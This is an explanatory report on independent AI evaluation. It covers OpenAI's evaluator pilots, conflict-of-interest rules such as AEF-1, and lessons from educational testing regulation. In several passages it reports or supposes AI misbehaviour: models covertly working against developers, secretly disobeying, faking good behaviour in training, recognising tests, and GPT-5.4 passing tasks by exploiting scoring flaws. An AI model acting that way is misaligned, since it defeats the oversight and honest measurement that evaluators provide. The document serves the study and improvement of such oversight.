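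### The terms of OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will choose what to investigate within the agreed access.

The table compares the terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have described with what Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments in general.

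| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks | Continuous |
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | At least alignment, monitoring of internal agents, and limits on what those agents can do |
| Contact with staff | Free with pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | No interviews among the published terms | Interviews, meetings and internal messages where relevant |
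| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrowly defined sensitive information |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, covering released models only | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Describing limits | Allowed | Allowed | Required where redactions affect conclusions |

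These terms restrict Transluce, which is unpaid, as much as they would restrict a paid evaluator.

One of the strictest rules is that Transluce can publish results only about released models. It will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If that model deceives its users more often than the released ones, Transluce can't tell the public, but it can tell the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will get the full report. The restriction matters because internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

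Apollo Research also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms that it is true (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show it. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

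The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees may be mistaken about systems they don't run, and a report shouldn't present rumours as fact. But it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that could otherwise be used to check what OpenAI says. It may also discourage employees from talking. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if only a few people are on the approved list, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it.

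OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such vetting has precedents. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to each nuclear inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them. Vetting protects secrets, but a developer could also use it to keep out an unusually tough examiner.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods, which restrict where an evaluator can work after an assessment. They protect the developer's secrets by delaying moves to competitors, and they protect the assessment by delaying moves to the developer itself, since an evaluator who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. AI evaluators do move to developers, as Balesni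 did when he left Apollo Research for OpenAI. But long waits would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts, so Charnock and colleagues put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts.

The most useful right in these contracts may be the right to describe their limits. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and regards them as essential to its pilot. Readers still don't see the missing evidence, but they can tell whether the evaluator looked and found nothing or OpenAI did not let it look.

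Transluce also has a reason to want OpenAI to invite it back. The two organizations intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the next assessment.

### Whether the pilots offer "employee-like access"

Critics say that the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

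Some of the assessors agree that their access was limited. Transluce wrote in its announcement that the pilot was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo may be unable to answer the question it set out to investigate.

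OpenAI replied to NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and had a way to get official statements on what they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

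Employees don't have access to everything, so "employee-like" access can have limits too. Charnock and colleagues define it as access comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and they accept limits on anything unrelated to the assessment. An employee in one of those jobs could presumably message a colleague about a strange test result without asking the company first. Apollo's assessors can't do this freely, so the pilots don't meet even this narrower definition.

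The lack of standards is a fair reason to start cautiously, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised more in September than it offered in November. The planned follow-up with Transluce supports the company's claim that access will grow. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them with credible partners, and hopes they will lead to what Altman promised.

### How to make access harder to withdraw

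Several recommendations by Charnock and colleagues would make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill. The developer would have to give a specific reason whenever it refused a request for information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and the contract would protect them from legal action for good-faith work within the agreed scope. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress.

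Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because a developer's systems change quickly and a report can soon be out of date. Evaluators would also no longer need a new invitation after each report. Developers who decide case by case may invite evaluators mainly when they expect good results. But evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they assess. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff or asking colleagues who work outside the developer to review the findings.

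Inspectors in some other industries work on site. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal meat inspector present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. These examples suggest that outsiders can work inside a company for long periods. But the law requires these inspectors, so a slaughterhouse can't replace a strict one by cancelling a contract, whereas an AI developer can agree to continuous access this year and end it the next.

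Voluntary assessment also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. A developer that gives evaluators access risks embarrassing findings and a court order for the evaluators' records. A competitor that gives no access avoids both risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could deter developers from taking part. They also recommend that evaluators eventually be able to take especially serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails.

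### How much evidence access produces

Less than two weeks after Altman's pledge, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised a different concern, that giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee useful results. In the summer investigation at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood Research were inside the company but had to ask how it had put together the data they were analysing. They also requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had limitations.

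The size of the task can defeat evaluators even if a developer hides nothing. Suppose a model secretly disobeys in one of every 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one case is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a case, the evaluator would have to read about 30,000 transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, six people working 40 hours a week would need more than ten weeks, over half of Apollo's four-month pilot. Searching with AI is faster, but the evaluator then needs to know how many cases the search misses. If the developer chooses which transcripts to hand over, the calculation no longer applies, because the sample isn't random.

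An evaluator learns more from access if it decides in advance what would prove a claim wrong. The claim "Our models have not tried to escape monitoring" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can test "Our monitors flag at least 95 per cent of such attempts" by staging attempts and counting how many are flagged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims. It also warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

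Access is not evidence, but that is a poor reason to give evaluators less of it. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR made findings that outsiders would have been unlikely to make. Access also makes the absence of a finding more informative. Suppose half of all developers have a particular fault, and an evaluator would detect it 80 per cent of the time with full access and 20 per cent of the time without it. A clean report then lowers the probability of a fault from 50 to 17 per cent with full access, but only to 44 per cent without it. A reader who doesn't know what access the evaluator had can't tell which figure applies.

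## What evaluators' independence rules cover and miss

An evaluator whose husband owns $200,000 of shares in a developer may still write an accurate report on it. She would be independent in fact but not in appearance, because an outsider who learned of the shares would have reason to doubt her. An evaluator with no recorded ties may appear independent but soften a report because he privately hopes to work for the developer. Other people can't observe that motive, so independence rules mostly deal with ties they can see.

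An evaluator can either disclose such a tie or remove it, for instance by selling the shares or leaving the assessment to a colleague. Disclosure is easier but less effective. In the earlier example, a clean report from an evaluator with full access lowered the probability of a fault from 50 to 17 per cent. If the evaluator would keep quiet about half of the faults it found, the same report would lower it only to 38 per cent. Readers who know of the conflict can allow for this, but they must guess how often the evaluator keeps quiet, and they still don't learn what it left out.

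### What AEF-1 requires

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, with a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the conditions as access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparent methods. Under AEF-1, evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and enough time. They must also control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

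The conflict-of-interest clauses include one ban and several disclosure requirements. The table lists the main clauses, based on quotations and descriptions by Bak-Coleman and Transluce.

| Clause | Requirement | What it does about a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator | Rules it out |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy | Leaves the details to the evaluator |
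| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Discloses it |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses equity ties, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it | Discloses it |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Discloses it |

The ban in clause 2.2 is narrow because a developer can influence an evaluator without controlling it. A developer that supplies half of an evaluator's income may have no say in how the evaluator is run. Yet in the earlier calculation, leniency towards a client of that size was profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 15 per cent.

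Because of clause 2.3, much depends on each evaluator's own policy. Transluce's policy goes beyond disclosure and bars anyone there from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it. Interests held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant also count.

Evaluators largely wrote AEF-1 for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, which studies biological risks, among its authors. People like these know which rules are workable, but they also had a reason to avoid rules that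 their own employers would fail. Dave and colleagues note that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions, which gives the standard some outside support.

### METR's test, the Forum's letter and stricter proposals

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes the broader test that Bak-Coleman applied to the Forum's members. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on an assessment and how those people contributed. It then considers whether publishing all of this would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports.

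The reasonable-person test has no list of relationships and no time limit, so it can cover a job offer, a close friendship or a sister's shares. But METR itself decides what the reasonable person would think, and people tend to see their own ties as harmless. METR could reduce this problem by giving a few dozen real outsiders an anonymous description of the conflict and asking what they think.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter sets conditions for embedded evaluators. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them (the condition Accenture appears to fail), or offer any reward that depends on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and mitigate conflicts of interest as well as disclose them.

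The ban on contingent pay rules out only the most obvious arrangement, a fee that depends on the findings. An evaluator paid a flat fee of $2 million may still have a better chance of being hired again if its findings are favorable. The letter responds to this problem by calling for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it doesn't specify who would provide the money.

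*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than either document, proposing measures that include public registers, cooling-off periods and limits on material revenue. A revenue limit would directly weaken the incentive created by the hope of a second fee. By the earlier calculation, limiting each client to 5 per cent of an evaluator's income would make honesty more profitable than dishonesty whenever the chance of exposure is above 1.5 per cent. But an evaluator with seven developers as clients would then need to earn at least 65 per cent of its income elsewhere.

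A public register of ties would help outsiders find conflicts that the evaluator thought too minor to mention. Bak-Coleman had to assemble a map of the field for his first post, with extensive help from AI, and he asks readers to report errors.

### Job offers and former employers

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in AEF-1 with a story about a brother and sister, Andy and Ann, who start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is assessing the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

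The employment question covers only people who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so Andy could truthfully answer no. But clause 2.4 of the standard also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and a job offer from the company under assessment is plainly one. Andy would therefore break the standard by not disclosing the offer, even though he had completed the checklist honestly. The general duty is a weak safeguard, however, because people who fill in a form tend to answer only the questions on it.

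Something similar to the job offer has already happened. One evaluator on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. As Bak-Coleman points out, the answer to AEF-1's employment question was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in the same report, so its practice here was better than the checklist. The conflict mattered more than usual because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to rely on the judgement of the people who had seen it.

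METR refuses money from AI companies, but its employees could still want jobs at them, and an employee can have more at stake than the organisation does. For example, an evaluator who earns $200,000 a year and could earn $800,000 at the developer would gain $2.4 million over four years by moving. If a harsh report lowers the chance of an offer by ten percentage points, it costs the evaluator an expected $240,000, more than a year's salary. A harsh report could also raise the chance of an offer, because a developer may want to hire the person who found its worst faults.

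This conflict is simple to remove. American federal officials generally may not work on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An evaluator could apply the same rule to its staff from the first serious conversation about a job, and would usually have to replace only one person on the team.

Ties to former employers are harder to deal with because they fade slowly. Scientific journals set a time limit. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman writes that every conflict policy he has read has such a limit, but AEF-1's employment question has none.

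He gives two examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the evaluations and infrastructure for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

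Neither man hid his past, which Bak-Coleman found on their own websites. Bak-Coleman also doesn't show that it affected either report. Hewitt may also have been reviewing his own work, but persuasion and mental health are different enough that the overlap may have been small. Still, readers shouldn't have to search for an evaluator's personal website to learn this. One line in each report would have been enough, and AEF-1 could require it by changing "simultaneously" to "in the past four years".

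A former employee may also still own shares in the developer. Transluce's recusal rule would apply to that financial conflict however long ago the person left.

### Relatives, competitors and donors

Transluce's rule covers a spouse's shares but not a sister's, a parent's or a close friend's. Widening the list would help with close relatives, but it can't work for friends and former colleagues, because nobody can list them all and, in a field this small, many evaluators will have several at each developer. METR's test suits these ties better because it depends on how much a tie would matter to an outsider, not on what kind of tie it is.

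Clause 2.2 also fails to cover competitors, because it bars control only by the developer whose system is under evaluation. As Bak-Coleman notes, the clause would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity that OpenAI held in it, but could still carry out the evaluation. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as a relevant conflict. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

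This gap probably matters little for embedded assessments, because a developer must agree to them. Anthropic, for example, would be unlikely to show its internal systems to an evaluator that OpenAI controlled, even if AEF-1 allowed it. The gap matters more for public rankings, which don't need the developer's consent. Meta has a large non-voting stake in Scale AI, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that gives it financial control. Even if Meta owned all of Scale AI, clause 2.2 would not bar Scale AI from ranking the models of Meta's competitors.

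Donors are further removed from the evaluation, and the rules cover them less. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor might give an evaluator $10 million a year and own $1 billion of a developer's shares. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 1 per cent, the donor would lose as much as a year's donation. Even if the donor didn't mind, perhaps having invested in order to give the profits away, the evaluator would know that a harsh report could lose money for the person who pays its salaries.

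Transluce publishes the share of its income that comes from developers' employees, but its policy counts only people who were employees when they gave the money. If two people each own $100 million of Anthropic's shares and both donate, but one resigned last month, the figure includes only the gift from the one who still works there. It also leaves out gifts from outside investors. METR's refusal of donations from developers' employees has the same limit, because it doesn't cover investors. Both organizations could close the gap by asking large donors to declare their stakes in developers and publishing the answers in broad ranges.

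Some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, as Bak-Coleman expected people to point out in reply. This removes the donor's private profit but not necessarily the conflict of interest. A vehicle that keeps the shares can give away more money when the developer prospers, and some of that money may go to evaluators.

### Shared funders and effective altruism

A broader criticism is that many evaluators belong to the same social and financial circle. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members grew out of an ecosystem built with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Some of the movement's largest donors regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

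Careers that span several of these organisations are common in the field, according to Bak-Coleman, who gives two examples. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member of the Forum, has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a university centre funded by the movement's donors, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the movement's charities. Requiring individuals to recuse themselves doesn't address these ties, because whoever takes over the assessment has the same funders and colleagues.

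Bak-Coleman compares AI evaluation to tobacco and drug research. The tobacco comparison is strongest where a company funds the research itself, as Philip Morris did when it set up a foundation for a "smoke-free world". METR and Transluce, as organisations, took no money from developers in 2025, though METR used free tokens from them. Bak-Coleman responds to this kind of defence by asking whether putting a charity between the evaluator and the industry is enough to prevent meaningful influence. It may not be if the charity's donor has large stakes in developers, but influence is harder to exert through a charity once it has paid out the grant.

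When Adan and colleagues classify who controls an evaluator's resources, they count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers. They count free computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. A grant offers less protection when it is due for renewal. An evaluator that depends on one funder for nearly all of its donations, as Epoch AI does, has to think about renewal every few years.

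The direction in which these ties would bias a report is also unclear. A donor who owns part of Anthropic has a reason to want mild findings about the company, but a donor who fears a catastrophe may prefer alarming ones, and the same person can have both motives. A shared outlook probably affects evaluators' choice of questions more than the answers they publish. If most of the money comes from people who worry about models escaping human control, evaluators will learn more about scheming than about, say, whether models treat benefit claimants fairly. Disclosure forms would not reveal this imbalance, because no individual report would be wrong.

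The Forum is less uniform than the charge implies. Its founding members include the research organisation RAND and a project at Princeton University, and Bak-Coleman himself exempts the Center for Democracy and Technology. The letter's signatories include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe, and Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial and gender bias in face recognition. Their signatures show that people outside the movement accept the letter's conditions, but not that the evaluators meet them.

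After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved with the Forum directed him to AEF-1, which he criticised in his second. He complains that almost all of its 39 references concern AI, that about a third are to its authors' own work, and that it ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. The Forum could answer that AEF-1 claims to set only minimum conditions, and its letter concedes that "far more work will be necessary". This is a reasonable defence of a first version, but a weaker one of the missing time limit, which the authors could have copied from any medical journal.

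Bak-Coleman's argument is about legitimacy as much as bias. The legitimacy argument doesn't require proof that any report was slanted, because the public has to decide whether to trust people whose work it can't check. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the United Nations has faced a similar complaint about an AI panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. But if evaluators are judged by appearance and every tie at two or three removes counts, almost nobody in the field passes. The public then can't distinguish an evaluator whose adviser once worked for a charity from one that is negotiating to sell itself to the developer.

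### The shortage of unconnected experts

The main argument for tolerating these ties is that few people can do the work, and nearly all of them have trained at a developer or worked for one of the same charities, or live with someone who has. Anthropic says evaluators need independence and expertise, including an understanding of models that fake good behaviour during training. Much of that knowledge comes from working inside developers. A strict rule could therefore exclude a slightly conflicted expert in favour of an independent evaluator who misses a fault the expert would have found.

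Most ties are to particular developers, which weakens this argument. If every qualified person had ties to exactly two of seven developers, and the ties were spread evenly, everyone would have a conflict, but five people in seven would have no tie to any given developer. An evaluator that assessed four developers in one report, as METR did in early 2026, would find only one person in seven with no tie to any of them, though it could assign different people to different companies. Real ties are probably concentrated at the largest developers, so unconnected people are hardest to find for the companies where they would be most useful.

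The calculation also shows why evaluators can't simply ban ties to competitors, since in this example nobody would be left. The cardiologists' compromise fits better, because a former OpenAI employee could help a team understand how Anthropic's monitoring works while a colleague without ties to either company wrote the conclusions. Shared funding is harder to solve this way because it affects the whole team.

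The shortage of evaluators is partly due to some researchers getting too little practice running evaluations. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint test of AI agents by an international network of government institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that the Kenyan team ran any of the models. In twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. AEF-1 can't correct this because it applies to evaluators who already have enough access to carry out an evaluation. Developers and the leading institutes could increase the number of evaluators by letting researchers like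 these run the models themselves and publish their findings.

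## Professional testing standards and the lack of an enforcer

Educational testing has had written professional standards since 1954. They are detailed and widely endorsed, but no organisation has the job of making test publishers follow them.

### What the Standards require

Three American associations write the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*: the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, each association's governing body has approved the text as best practice for its members. The current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, NCME's *President's Message* reported that a revision was on track for public comment in early autumn.

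The opening chapter, *Validity*, treats validity as a property of a conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test. Good evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not make the test valid for judging their teachers. The publisher must state what the scores mean and supply evidence for each intended use. If it claims that coaching hardly affects scores, it must document how much scores change with coaching.

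The Standards also place a duty on people who use the scores, who must themselves justify any use the publisher has not validated. Suppose an evaluator offers a hacking benchmark only for ranking models, and a ministry uses it to decide whether to warn hospitals. The ministry would need its own evidence that the scores are informative about real attacks.

The 1999 edition of the *Standards for educational and psychological testing* called for reasonable efforts to stop test-takers from getting scores by fraud and made test users responsible for protecting test materials "at all times", according to Sacramento State's *Test Security*. NCME (2019) recommends a fuller security system to prevent, detect, investigate and resolve breaches, with penalties and compensation for exposed questions. The contents list of the 2014 edition of the *Standards* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) includes chapters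 on documentation and on the responsibilities of test users.

A publisher that ignores the standards faces little penalty from the associations. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report that the US Congress requested on the use of tests, found that AERA and NCME encouraged compliance but did not monitor or enforce it. APA did enforce its ethical principles, but the worst penalty appeared to be expulsion from the association.

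Publishers can also lose business by following the Standards. The guide to the Iowa tests warned schools not to hold pupils back a year because of a test score alone. Chicago's promotion policy showed that officials could ignore such warnings. According to the National Research Council, publishers knew that such clients would go to a competitor if they refused to sell to them.

### One standard applied to an AI evaluation

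Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises and concludes that it would be of little use to criminals. Standard 1.10 covers statistical results offered as evidence for such a conclusion. It requires a description of the test conditions detailed enough for readers to judge whether the results apply to their own situation. The report should also point out any condition that differs from normal use and could affect performance.

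The official comment on the standard lists examples of such conditions, and most have a close equivalent in AI. The evidence in the table comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), except for the row on preparation.

| Condition in the Standards | Equivalent for a model | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Computing budget | In a hacking test by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent |
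| How the publisher gives the test | The harness, meaning the tools and software that let the model act | GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when its harness preserved important details from earlier steps |
| Motivation | Whether the model does its best | When high scores could have led to retraining or a blocked release, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs of recognising a test in 52 per cent of samples |
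| Prior preparation | Contamination and training on similar tasks | Models have reproduced the official solutions to benchmark tasks from memory |

If the evaluator in the example used 10 million tokens, a well-funded criminal could use ten times as many. A relative improvement of 59 per cent would raise the score from 30 to about 48 per cent. The evaluator could still report 30 per cent, but only as the model's performance with that budget. OpenAI likewise recommends calling such a score a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out.

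A full description of the test conditions does not guarantee a correct result, so someone also has to check the evaluation itself. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator that skipped this review could fully describe its budget and harness and still publish a figure about twice as high as it should be.

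### Madaus's proposal for an independent auditor

George Madaus, an American testing researcher, wanted an outside body to do this checking. In March 1992 he published *An Independent Auditing Mechanism for Testing*, a critique of the existing ways to challenge a test. He returned to the subject in June, when a national council was proposing a system of national tests and a new body to write guidelines for them.

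Madaus (1992), in *By All Measures*, argued that a body could not impartially oversee its own activities, and that a separate organisation should audit both the new body and the tests. He noted that Americans regulated cars, toys and cat food but left testing largely unregulated, despite its effect on children's education and adults' jobs. Doctors, he argued, would not give millions of healthy children a new treatment without asking whether it was safe and effective. He added that it had taken an outsider, the physician Cannell, to expose the states' above-average scores.

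Over the next few years, Madaus and his colleagues developed a milder plan. The National Research Council describes a commission of experts and test users that would monitor important testing programmes, publish its judgements, sponsor research and help publishers improve. The commission would have no regulatory powers and would not award a seal of approval.

The National Research Council saw three weaknesses in the commission: experts disagree about some testing practices, publishers could refuse to submit their tests, and schools could ignore the commission's verdicts. The Council thought these problems might shrink if the commission earned a good reputation, because buyers would ask why a test had not been reviewed and people suing over a test could cite a negative review.

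### Objections from the testing profession

Lee Cronbach, who chaired the committee behind the 1954 standards, had a more basic objection. He said in a farewell talk, *A Valedictory*, that he would hate to see the standards become enforceable. His committee had meant them to educate. They set out questions that a publisher should answer so that a trained user could decide whether a test suited a given purpose. The committee had rejected a seal of approval because every test has many possible uses. If an official body certified a test for one use, people might stop trying it for others that might be sound.

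Cronbach also doubted that anyone could write rules specific enough to enforce and general enough to cover even one area of testing, because new kinds of test need different checks. The standards assumed that publishers would finish their research before selling a test. But in the 1990s, states were rushing tests into use to meet political deadlines, and he expected the documentation to arrive about two years late.

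That last point is even stronger for AI. A developer may replace a model several times in two years, and a rule written for chatbots may be useless for agents that work by themselves for days. But Cronbach's objections apply mainly to certifying tests against a fixed rulebook. An auditor could instead check whether the evidence supports one published claim, such as "this model would give a novice little help in making a biological weapon". Cronbach wanted trained users to ask similar questions, but the auditor would also publish the answers. Most people who rely on AI evaluations have neither the training nor the access to check such claims themselves.

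Cronbach didn't think self-regulation was working, either. He said professional organisations were not prepared to protect the public from inaccurate results, and that it usually took a political fight or a public relations disaster to get a testing programme properly examined. In one case he knew of, 45 per cent of pupils had received a score of 3. A second marker who gave every paper a 3 without reading it would have agreed with the first marker 45 per cent of the time. He warned that a publisher could find 60 per cent agreement, only a little better than that, and announce that its marking was accurate. An independent auditor would quickly notice the problem with this claim.

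### Published reviews

The Buros Center for Testing already does part of what Madaus proposed. It publishes the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, in which specialists review commercial tests, and the latest edition covers more than 150. Buros sells the reviews of a test online for $15, so it doesn't depend on the test's publisher for that income.

According to Buros Center for Testing's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a test can be reviewed only if its publisher has documented at least minimal technical information, such as evidence of reliability and validity. The publisher must also submit the test, according to a library guide from Carlow University. A publisher that expects a bad review can therefore avoid one by not submitting its test. Buyers can treat a missing review as a warning, but a test may also lack one because it is too old or the yearbook had no room for it.

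Reviews are also slow. Buros had published 19 yearbooks by 2015 and has published only three more since. A similar yearbook for AI could review benchmarks and evaluators' methods, which last for years, but its reviews of individual models would often appear after developers had replaced those models. Reviewers would need permission to examine private tests, but not public benchmarks.

### Courts and contracts

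Courts, unlike reviewers, can order someone to change a practice, but they have enforced testing standards unevenly. The National Research Council describes a 1977 case about South Carolina's use of fixed cut-off scores on a national exam to certify new teachers. ETS, which wrote the exam, told the court that this use was improper, but the court allowed it. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that pupils should have the chance to learn what a test covers, but the ruling was binding in only one region of the country.

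Someone also has to sue, which means the pupil or parent needs to know that the test was faulty, find a lawyer and wait, sometimes for years. Often only expert witnesses can see the questions, and they testify in secret, so the public may learn nothing if the case fails. People harmed by a poorly evaluated AI model would face the same difficulties, and would also have to prove that a better evaluation would have prevented the harm.

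A contract can be more precise. Lyons and Hall (2016) of the Center for Assessment, an American consultancy, recommend that testing companies' reports show clearly how their procedures follow the Standards. A state could make such a report a condition of payment. A hospital buying an AI system could likewise require an evaluation report that describes the budget, the harness and the contamination checks, and claim its money back if the description was false.

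Enforcing testing standards through contracts works best when the buyer bears the risk. A hospital buying a model has little reason to pay for tests of whether that model could help terrorists. Contracts between developers and their evaluators are even weaker, because neither side may want to enforce a strict standard if both would benefit from a lenient report.

### A regulator with the power to fine

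In England, exam boards that offer regulated qualifications must by law follow conditions set by Ofqual, the regulator discussed earlier. A 2009 act lets Ofqual fine boards that break them. Ofqual can enforce its conditions without a board agreeing to a review or pupils suing.

One case involved the conflict between selling a test and selling preparation for it. In 2023, 195 people who marked exams for Pearson also worked for it as tutors under a government programme. Education Business reported that they had marked 7,244 papers with a potential conflict of interest. The examiners had not declared their tutoring, and Pearson had not compared its lists of examiners and tutors. According to FE Week, other examiners re-marked any compromised papers before pupils got their grades.

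Ofqual fined Pearson £250,000 for this and for failing to follow its own rules on keeping exam papers confidential. Even if the whole fine were for the marking, it would be about £35 per paper. Pearson said it had reported the conflicts to Ofqual on its own initiative, so the case is better evidence that Ofqual can punish faults than that it can find them.

In December 2025 Ofqual announced three more fines for Pearson. Ofqual's *Pearson* (2025) imposed one of them, £750,000 over a GCSE English exam. According to Ofqual, the three fines brought Pearson's total to seven, the largest being £1.2 million in 2022 for failures in reviewing marks between 2016 and 2019. Ofqual's *Undertaking and notices of monetary penalty and costs recovery* (2026) records a £150,000 fine that another awarding organisation, EAL, received in July.

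Seven fines could mean that the regulator is vigilant or that its fines are too small to change Pearson's behaviour. A delay like the three years between the marking failures and the record fine would be a serious weakness in AI regulation, because a regulator would need to act before a dangerous model had spread. Still, English parents can read what went wrong and what it cost the company. Ofqual regulates examiners but not schools. A regulator for AI would need to decide whether its rules should bind evaluators, developers or both, because even an excellent evaluation achieves little if the developer ignores it.

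### Guidance written by AI developers

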